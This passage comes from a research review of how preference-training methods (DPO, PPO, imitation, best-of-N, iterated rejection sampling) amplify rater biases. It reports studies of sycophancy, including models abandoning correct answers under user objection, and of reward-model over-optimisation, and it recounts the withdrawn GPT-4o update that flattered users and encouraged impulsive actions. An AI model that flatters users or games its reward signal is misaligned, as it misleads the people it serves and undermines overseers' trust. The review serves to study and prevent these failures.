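|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each figure is based on 200 test pairs and could be off by about 7 points, but the trend is clear. The conditions favoured the bias because the filtering had left no other pairs involving the format to counteract the added ones. Similarly, nothing counteracted the dishonest rater's labels about a rare brand.

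Zhang and colleagues next used a reward model with both biases to train a version of Llama-3-8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. Offline DPO did this once for 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, with new answers and an updated reference model in each. The last column shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

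| Method | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

The bold-text figures allow a rough test of the stricter measure. If each of five sampled answers has a 0.37% chance of containing bold text, at least one will contain it in no more than 1.9% of cases, however highly the reward model scores it. Assuming the training and test prompts were alike, offline DPO's chosen answers therefore had bold text at most 1.9% of the time, and one round of perfect imitation of those answers could not have exceeded that rate. The DPO-trained model reached 4.2%. PPO raised the rate much further, using a reward model whose original data had bold text in only about 0.7% of the chosen answers. For lists, which the starting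 model already used often, the reported numbers show only that the rate rose.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods, which keep generating and scoring new answers, increase format biases more than offline DPO does. The new answers do seem to matter. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, iterative DPO had about as much bias as offline DPO had after using all of them, so the later increase came from repetition and not simply from more data. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which ten rounds at β = 1 gave the same result as one round at β = 0.1.

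But the methods that wrote more bold text also had higher win rates, which suggests that they had changed the model more in general. PPO also started with a KL penalty of 0.01, a tenth of DPO's. The win rates are a little suspect, because GPT-4 is the judge on this benchmark, and in the same paper it preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time. We can't tell from this study which method adds the most formatting for a given gain in quality.

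Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling, but with a different starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Choosing the best of 256 samples with the doubly biased reward model raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These rises of 7 to 9 points are small for best-of-256 selection, which can shift a model's output distribution by up to 4.5 nats, so most of the selection must have favored other qualities. Because the starting model differs, these results can't be compared directly with the DPO and PPO figures in the table.

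### When the reward only sometimes favours the error

Flattery is harder to study than bold text because raters value both agreement and correctness, which conflict when the user is wrong. The reward can therefore be higher for agreeing with the user on one prompt and for correcting them on the next.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the direction of that preference predicts the effect of optimisation. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

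Then they let an instruction-tuned model answer freely and applied best-of-N sampling with the same reward model. As N increased, the share of answers agreeing with the mistake rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. They had measured the reward model's preference on a different model's answers, so using it to predict these changes was not circular.

Across the full set of prompts, a PPO-trained version of the model agreed with users' mistakes more often than the supervised version. Correcting the user scored higher on average for most prompts, so the direction of the average scores can't explain this result alone. Perhaps the score gaps were larger on the prompts where agreement scored higher, or a few very persuasive wrong answers received exceptionally high scores. The experiment also compared two finished models rather than testing a controlled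 change to one training step.

Earlier experiments by Sharma and colleagues gave mixed results. They examined the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant. This reward model had learned from human and machine judgments, and they measured three kinds of sycophancy in it. Feedback sycophancy is criticizing a text more gently when the user claims to like it. Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to match the user's guess. Mimicry is repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

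Choosing the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased. Both procedures used the same reward model, but the starting models and prompts were different, so the opposite changes in mimicry may have little to do with the choice of method. All three kinds of sycophancy were also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

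Whether a flattering answer is preferred seems to depend heavily on the alternative. The Claude 2 reward model preferred a convincing endorsement of the user's mistake 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare statement that the user was wrong. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. If the model being trained rarely writes good corrections, raters or a reward model will have little chance to reward them.

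### What makes a bias grow

The strength of the raters' preference poorly predicts how often the trained model shows the trait. Raters preferred Markdown in as large a share of its mixed pairs as they did women's names, yet only the names came to dominate the model's outputs. This is probably because some of the name pairs differed only in the signature. All of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues added likewise differed only in format. A model can fit the label on such a pair only by changing how it treats the trait. Pairs in ordinary ratings rarely differ in just one trait, so a model can fit the label using other differences instead. Experiments that use single-trait pairs to introduce a bias therefore probably overstate how fast a similar preference would spread from real ratings.

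The starting model can matter even more than the labels. Hahm and colleagues used the preference data from their keyword experiment to train reward models for two ordinary models, in which the keyword had no link with quality. At each model's best win rate, PPO had raised the keyword rate from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The rate had reached 100% in the model that produced the data, where improving the answers also meant using the keyword more often.

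Hahm and colleagues also varied how much better the answers with the keyword were. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling still raised the keyword's rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. The keyword appeared only in the chosen answer in 22.6% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.7%, because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, its rate did not rise.

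## What happens when the same ratings are imitated and contrasted?

Blank and colleagues directly compared imitation with contrast while studying how models learn to abandon correct answers when a user objects. Their result is the most direct evidence available, but it bears on rater bias only indirectly because many of their labels record which model wrote an answer, not what a rater thought of it.

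### Giving in to a user who objects

The researchers used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, following the delta learning recipe. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 open models. The other 10,000 are longer conversations.

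In the two-turn test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and the user then objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." All 49 models in the study had answered the 1,000 questions correctly, so any change makes the answer wrong. The model changed its answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

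The rise from 12% to 32% applies only to objections in which the user doesn't suggest another answer. When the user did suggest a wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and about as often afterward. And because the model's first answer is always right, the test can't distinguish a wish to please from a general willingness to reconsider, which would be useful when the first answer was wrong.

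### Eight objectives on one dataset

Blank and colleagues then trained the pre-DPO model on the same data with other objectives. One run was plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The others used contrastive objectives, including ORPO, APO-Zero and APO-Down. ORPO adds a contrast between the two answers to the ordinary imitation loss and uses no reference model. APO-Zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-Down lowers both, the rejected one more.

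| Training | Gave in | Second answers with no readable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

Imitation produced a rise of 8.8 points, 46% of DPO's 19.1. Every other contrastive method matched or exceeded DPO.

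The last column matters because the rates exclude answers from which no choice could be read. If the model had stood firm in all of those answers, DPO's rate would fall to about 30% and IPO's to about 31%, still well above imitation's, but APO-Down's would fall to roughly imitation's level. APO-Down had also damaged the model in other ways, since the model repeated its correct first answer on only 55% of the questions.

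The ORPO row is perhaps the most informative. ORPO includes the imitation loss, nearly all its answers were readable, and its rise was more than three times that of imitation alone. Its learning rate was only 1.6 times as high.

The training settings are otherwise hard to compare. The learning rate was five times higher for imitation than for DPO, so a lower rate does not explain why imitation lagged, although the same rate can have very different effects under different losses. This version of DPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, so for a 500-token answer its β of 5 corresponds to about 0.01 in the formula used so far, which allows the model to move very far from the reference model. The IPO run's listed settings appear to include an added imitation loss, so it probably did not test IPO alone.

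Blank and colleagues report no KL divergences for these models, so readers can't tell whether DPO would still be ahead of imitation at the same distance from the reference model. The margins of error, about 1 point, cover only the sampling of test questions, not the variation between training runs.

### Which model wrote the answer

The researchers next varied which models wrote the answers. They trained 15 more models with DPO, each on answers from two models in the same family, and measured how often those two models gave in to objections. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in (R² = 0.76). A selection of the results shows how far a DPO-trained model can depart from the behavior of the model that wrote its chosen answers.

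| Author of chosen answers (own rate) | Author of rejected answers (own rate) | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
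| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

In the second row, the chosen answers came from a model that gave in about half as often as the student before training. Imitating that model perfectly would have lowered the student's rate from 12.5% to 6.7%, but DPO raised it to 28%. In the sixth row, the chosen answers came from a source that gave in more than twice as often as the student, but DPO slightly lowered the student's rate.

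But the ratio doesn't fully explain the results. In the third row the chosen author was slightly *less* prone to giving in than the rejected one, and the student's rate still nearly doubled. In the fourth the two authors were almost equal, and the result was similar. In all four rows, a larger model wrote the chosen answers. Larger models in the Qwen family also tend to give in more often, so the correlation doesn't fully separate two explanations: the student may be learning the authors' sycophancy, or something else about larger models' answers that makes it give in. The OLMo-2 pairs favour the first explanation, because the smaller model was more sycophantic there and the student's rate rose when its answers were chosen, but both probably play a part.

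The last row reverses the labels of the first. The student trained on the reversed labels almost never gave in to sycophancy, but it also became a worse model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers ran past the length limit before stating a choice.

### No overt flattery to find

Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In all 11, both answers complied with the user's request.

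The labels didn't favor agreement in general, either. Blank and colleagues had a language model score how strongly each answer endorsed the user's position, and the average scores for chosen and rejected answers were nearly identical. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a belief, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time if the belief was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. By this measure, the ratings were biased against the fault that the student acquired, and a developer auditing them for a preference for flattery would have passed them.

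Attempts to filter out the cause failed. One method compares the change in the model's internal activations during DPO with the difference between the two answers in each pair, then removes the pairs that match best. Removing 30,000 pairs this way reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% in earlier work, but removing 60,000 had no effect on this one.

Another method, logit-linear selection, scores each pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic would raise a model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 top-scoring delta learning pairs added less than 3 points compared with a random 25,000. The method did work on Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also used it to select pairs from that collection, and DPO on them raised the targeted trait in all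 five student models tested, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. Blank and colleagues suggest that the signal in the OLMo data is too evenly spread for selection to help. Training on 75,000 random delta learning pairs was enough to reach the full DPO model's rate.

A DPO stage doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3 gave in 11.4% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 7.0% after its original DPO stage, which used pairs judged by GPT-4o. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but rewrote the answers with the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. In OLMo's own data, the half judged by GPT-4.1 also produced a smaller rise than the half labelled by which model wrote each answer. This is mildly reassuring about ratings in the ordinary sense, since the largest effects came from data in which the individual answers were not judged.

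The study covers one behaviour in student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It shows that contrast can strengthen a trait that indirectly separates chosen from rejected answers, and that imitating the same chosen answers strengthened it less. It doesn't show how either method handles a preference that raters actually hold.

### A judge with a favourite animal

A smaller experiment comes closer to that, because a biased judge supplies the labels. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B continue each list of numbers five times. A second copy, told that it loved cats, was the judge. They scored each continuation by how much that instruction raised the probability the judge gave it, compared with a neutral instruction. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected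 answer.

The researchers trained one student to imitate the chosen lists and another with DPO on the pairs. They also trained a student of each kind with the labels swapped, then asked all of them to pick a favourite from five animals. The preference for cats differed between normal and swapped labels by 1.22 points with imitation, 13.34 with DPO, and 6.57 with DPO after a round of imitation. For lions, the preference shifted relative to a control model by 1.98 points with imitation and 9.51 with DPO.

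This design has advantages over the OLMo comparison because the student generated every answer itself. Imitation therefore couldn't copy another model's patterns, and the bias entered only through the judge's choices. In this report's terms, the imitating student received one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with five draws. The ranking matches what the algebra of the optimum predicts.

The size of the gap is less trustworthy because DPO used up to 30,000 training examples, while imitation used 10,000. Magistrali and colleagues also had trouble getting consistent results across animals, and pandas showed the weakest effect.

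Because a neutral judge's view is subtracted from the scores, the labels contain little except the bias. Ordinary ratings would also reflect everything else a judge responds to, which would obscure the bias. In the design used in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the neutral part made up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect, yet reinforcement learning on whole scores still passed a judge's favourite animal to a student. Evidently, a hidden preference can be transmitted without a contrastive loss on pairs.

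### When training repeats

The earlier calculations suggested that repeated imitation would catch up with DPO. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested repeated imitation in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, using traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and misanthropy. They gave a model a trait, then trained each successive model on its predecessor's answers. Another language model scored the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, from the fourth cycle on, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

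With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed level or faded. They sometimes grew, but small changes to the set-up could prevent this. In one set-up, the optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but died out when it had learned from 26. With enough data, a trait could persist for 20 cycles without growing. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

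With DPO, by contrast, the traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous model, and in some runs they reached an extreme. The preference pairs always favored the latest model's answer over the original model's, to simulate users who consistently prefer newer models.

This growth may not come from contrast, because the fine-tuning runs normally restarted from the original model in each cycle and the DPO runs did not. When Roe and colleagues restarted DPO in the same way, the growth mostly vanished, and they conclude that continual training is the most likely cause. No rater chose anything in these runs, so they don't test repeated imitation of *selected* answers. Without selection, there is no reason for imitation to strengthen a trait, since a model that perfectly copies its own answers doesn't change. Roe and colleagues found roughly this result.

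### Training against stereotypes

Researchers who want to remove social bias make the same comparison using labels that favour anti-stereotypical answers. In most cases, contrastive training did better than imitation, whereas it should have done worse if it simply picked up faults more readily than good behaviour.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained six open models on StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical continuation of a sentence with an anti-stereotypical one. It trained one copy of each model to imitate the anti-stereotypical continuations and another on the pairs with DPO. The table gives the share of answers that avoided the stereotype on BBQ, whose questions don't contain enough information to justify either choice.

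| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 52.1% | 58.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B chat | 53.9% | 46.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 40.3% | 45.9% |

DPO beat imitation on five of the six models, and again on a test with longer conversations. It also seemed to generalize better to kinds of bias missing from the training data. Training with DPO on gender stereotypes alone worked about as well as training with it on every type, whereas imitation needed the full range. However, these gains came mainly from Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly every version of either method made the results worse on Qwen2.5-7B.

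The score counts an anti-stereotypical guess as bias-free even though the question supports no guess at all, so a model that always picked the opposite stereotype would score 100%. Training could plausibly produce such a reversal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, tracked how often Llama 3 8B preferred the stereotypical sentence, where 50% means balance. The figure began at about 68% and kept falling during DPO training, so the bias would reverse unless the developer stopped at the right moment. It was difficult to get the figure below 50% with fine-tuning.

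The researchers acknowledge that their fine-tuning data mixed stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences equally, so the imitation target was already balanced. Another baseline in the same paper, trained on the anti-stereotypical sentences, is a better comparison. It ended at 55% with Llama 3 8B and 48% with Mistral 7B. Imitating one-sided data therefore also came close to balance, and slightly passed it with Mistral 7B, but this baseline wasn't run alongside DPO at the same number of steps.

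DPO's overshoot follows from its loss. Every pair favours the anti-stereotypical sentence, and the labels don't set a target of preferring it only half the time.

Imitation works better than contrast when the model has to learn a behavior it doesn't already have. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) required each answer to combine words for two kinds of trait. Fine-tuning achieved this in 99.87% of answers and DPO in 4.51%, although a third of the DPO model's answers contained at least one of the two kinds. The paper concludes that all methods that learn from pairs, including RLHF, share this failure, but one task is far too little evidence for that. The result resembles the one for planted subjects in PoisonBench.

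### Favouring a relative

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that seems to contradict the OLMo result. The paper measures how much a judge favours models trained on the judge's own output. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. The leakage score is the average of this excess over both judges.

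With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% after fine-tuning and 5.2% after DPO. It was −2.7% when the untrained student was given four examples in its prompt. At first glance, imitation seems to pass on far more of a judge's preferences than contrast does.

But the two students learned from different kinds of data. For fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Gemini each wrote 30,000 answers, which the student learned to imitate. For DPO, the student first learned from human-written data, and GPT-4o and Gemini only marked which of two answers they preferred. The paper attributes the result to training on pairs, which it says reduces memorisation, but the difference in data may be enough to explain it.

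Another of its tests supports the same conclusion. When a separate model rewrote students' answers to remove their distinctive style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had almost as large an effect. Much of what the judges favoured was therefore style and formatting, which imitation copies directly.

### OpenAI's early models

An older comparison uses real human ratings at commercial scale, though it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained their successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

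The post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* describes a test in which a user introduces themselves, states a view about language research and asks whether the model agrees. Models with only pretraining agreed with the user slightly more than half the time, whatever their size. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic, while the older FeedME model, text-davinci-001, was much less so.

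A model trained to imitate top-rated answers could therefore still be strongly sycophantic, and two models trained by nominally the same method differed more from each other than the later one did from the PPO model. The models also had different starting points and presumably different ratings, so the test can't isolate the effect of the method. None of them used methods such as DPO, so the test doesn't cover those. It does show that never training against a rejected answer isn't enough to avoid sycophancy.

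### A taste for bias, or a stronger dose of everything?

DPO's lead over imitation in the OLMo data has two possible explanations. Contrast may strengthen biases more than it strengthens useful lessons. Or it may teach the model every difference between chosen and rejected answers, good or bad, more strongly than imitation does.

Most of the evidence favours the second reading. As Blank and colleagues increased the number of delta learning pairs, the student's sycophancy grew along nearly the same curve as its ability to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. The model gave in 17.9% of the time at 20,000 pairs and 27.3% at 50,000, and imitation's 21.3% falls between the two. On this one measure, imitating the whole dataset looks like a fairly small dose of DPO. The debiasing studies also fit this reading, because the stronger dose mostly helped there until it went too far.

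Imitation may have produced less sycophancy simply because it improved the model less. On the wider set of benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used, it did worse than DPO. On MMLU, the imitation model scored 58.0% and the DPO model 57.5%, which could support the first reading because imitation appears to have taught the model as much with less sycophancy. But MMLU barely measures what preference training teaches. The reference model already scored 56.3%, and part of the small gain over it came from more readable answers.

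The word "stronger" in the second reading needs amending, though, because the Qwen3-4B pair shows that the two methods need not push in the same direction. The pair's chosen answers came from a model that gave in less often than the student, so longer or harder faithful imitation should have made the student firmer. DPO made it give in more than twice as often. Blank and colleagues didn't run imitation on that pair, though the test would have been informative and taken little compute.

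None of these studies trains models both ways on the same human ratings at several strengths and plots each model's trait rate against a broad measure of quality, which would answer the question. If the two curves coincided, contrast would only reach the same combinations of trait rate and quality faster. If DPO's curve showed more of the trait at every level of quality, contrast would amplify rater bias more than imitation does.

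## Does a separate reward model dampen or enlarge the bias?

In theory, a separate reward model makes no difference if ratings are unlimited, the reward model can represent the raters' preferences and the language model can represent the best policy. Under those conditions, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same optimum. If any condition fails, the two methods can learn different things from the same labels. They also train on different answers, since DPO normally uses a fixed set that raters have seen and reinforcement learning uses new ones that they haven't.

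### When one of the models is too weak

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) determines which method performs best when a model is too limited for its task. It assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and judges each trained model by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
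|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best policy | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Language model cannot | Reward-model RL is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model is good but the language model is limited, reinforcement learning finds the best policy the language model can represent. DPO instead finds the policy that best fits the rated pairs, which may not be the best policy overall. When the reward model is poor, reinforcement learning maximises the wrong score. DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't fit a separate reward model. If both models are too weak but equally flexible, the two methods perform equally well, and a version of DPO that collects labels on new answers can outperform both.

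A weak reward model can create a bias that no rater had. Suppose half of the reference model's answers flatter, and 70% of the flattering answers and 30% of the plain ones are good. Raters ignore flattery and prefer a good answer to a bad one 75% of the time. When one answer flatters and the other is plain, they choose the flattering one 60% of the time, because flattering answers are more often good. A reward model that can detect flattery but not quality will learn a 60/40 preference for flattery. At β = 0.1, reinforcement learning against it produces 98% flattering answers, of which 70% are good. DPO with a language model that can recognise quality produces 70% flattering answers, nearly all of them good.

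The opposite case is less reassuring than the table suggests. In this analysis, the "true reward" is whatever score explains the raters' choices, including any bias they share, so a method that recovers it more accurately also recovers that bias more accurately.

### When ratings are scarce

Shi and colleagues argue that reward models need fewer ratings to learn from than language models do. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a language model has to choose each token according to what might follow it. The function the language model must learn therefore combines the reward with the reference model's behavior, and it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

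They prove this for an artificial task with two-token answers, in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. With n rated pairs, the reward model's error shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

That advantage depends on a fitting method that searches for the few features that matter. For the computationally practical version of that method, the proven error is larger than DPO's at the dataset sizes where DPO's lower limit applies. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither version. If the theory carries over to ordinary training, the same advantage would apply to learning rater bias, because length and bullet points are the kind of simple feature that a reward model would pick up from few ratings.

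The experiments used GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and treated another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. Reward-model RL did better when half of the language model's layers were frozen, while DPO with fresh labels did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward was larger with fewer pairs. These results match the theory, but the experiments measured overall reward and didn't track any individual trait.

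A separate reward model also doesn't guarantee that what the raters liked will carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO's win rate against reference summaries fell from 85% on Reddit to 38% on news. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average for its group, fell only from 63% to 59%. With OLMo 3 7B, however, DPO lost 1 point and GRPO lost 8. Fine-tuning on chosen answers lost 23 points with Llama and 4 with OLMo, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

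### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the answers with the gold model.

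They found that the gold score follows a simple curve. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

gold score under best-of-N = D × (a − bD)

gold score under RL = D × (a − b log D),

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under the best-of-N formula, all the improvement is gone by four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the RL formula, that takes about 7.4 times. Larger reward models and more ratings raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

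RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, since a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. This weakens the case for comparing DPO and imitation at equal distances from the reference model. It is safer to compare how often a trait appears in each method's outputs when their quality is equal.

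The problem persists without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4's preference for the summaries rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference, and the RL formula fitted the curve well. With a weak penalty, performance often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and its largest model showed little or none.

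They also measured how closely DPO's implicit reward tracked the length of an answer. The correlation was strongest in the smallest model, and at every model size it was strongest under a strong KL penalty. A strong penalty limits how much the model changes, but apparently a larger share of that change then affects length. Raising β, which strengthens the penalty, is therefore an imprecise way to control length bias.

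### How far can the ratings support optimisation?

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality follows a normal distribution, and the achievable gain, in standard deviations of quality, is at most

√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Moving further from the reference model helps until the allowed KL divergence is about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond that, the ratings contain too little information to guide further optimisation, and the model risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 6 nats.

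Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score under best-of-N grew roughly with the square root of log M, and an idealised form of RL gave the same pattern. The pattern also held when the labels included random errors, with about a third of the labels disagreeing with the gold model's ranking. A plain logarithm fitted some runs about as well, but under either fit, each extra rating adds less than the one before. They have not yet tested the rule with human raters or by training a language model.

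These curves show only the errors that the reward model adds to the raters' own, so none of them would reveal a bias that raters share. In the work by Gao and by Aouad, the gold model both supplies the ratings and scores the result. If it scored flattery highly, flattery would count as quality. In the earlier example with both quality and flattery, a model reached 96% flattery only about 1.7 nats from the reference model, a distance that a developer relying on these curves could easily consider safe. More ratings make this worse in one respect, because they justify moving further from the reference model, which gives a shared bias more room to grow.

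### Rejection sampling, one round after another

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning inherits the reward model's errors because that model picks the answers to imitate. One round with 16 draws passes on a modest amount of this error, since it moves the language model 1.84 nats.

Selection pressure grows quickly if the developer repeats the process with the same reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers from a model that already writes best-of-16 answers is the same as choosing the best of 256 from the original, provided that scores don't tie. A third round is equivalent to best-of-4,096. In the earlier example, where quality followed a normal distribution and flattery added 0.41 to the score, the share of flattering answers rises from 30% to 46% after one round, then to about 57% and 65%. The distance from the reference model reaches 4.5 nats after the second round and 7.3 after the third,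 where over-optimisation is a real risk.

Developers can collect fresh ratings between rounds and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with PPO, a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but hadn't disappeared after four, and most of the gains came in the first three. Training each new reward model on all the ratings so far worked much better than using only the latest ratings. Restarting the language model from its original version was safer than continuing from the previous round's version, which often couldn't recover from early over-optimisation.

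Repeated rejection sampling should benefit from fresh ratings for the same reason, because they correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the language model now writes. A preference that the raters share would survive, though. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label every round, so its preferences entered the data again each time.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

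OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains these models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

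A small change in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, the primary signal takes 0.2 off the score of a flattering answer, and the user signal adds 0.4. Flattery then lowers the answer's overall score by 0.02 if user votes have 30% of the weight, but raises it by 0.04 if they have 40%. If the reference model flatters 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal rate of flattery falls to 26% at the lower weight and rises to 39% at the higher one.

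Users' votes may also be more biased than hired raters' votes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they often share the misconception in the prompt. Nobody has tested this, but ChatGPT's votes do come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

This case doesn't show whether reinforcement learning amplified the bias in the votes more than another method would have. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that changes that looked beneficial individually did harm in combination. OpenAI didn't publish a version trained without the votes, or one trained on them with DPO or imitation. It also didn't report how often users had rewarded flattery, so outsiders can't calculate how much training amplified the bias in the data.

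OpenAI's failure to catch the problem is more informative. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI took that as a reason to release it, although some expert testers felt something was off. A model that flatters users will pass a test based on which model they prefer. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time.

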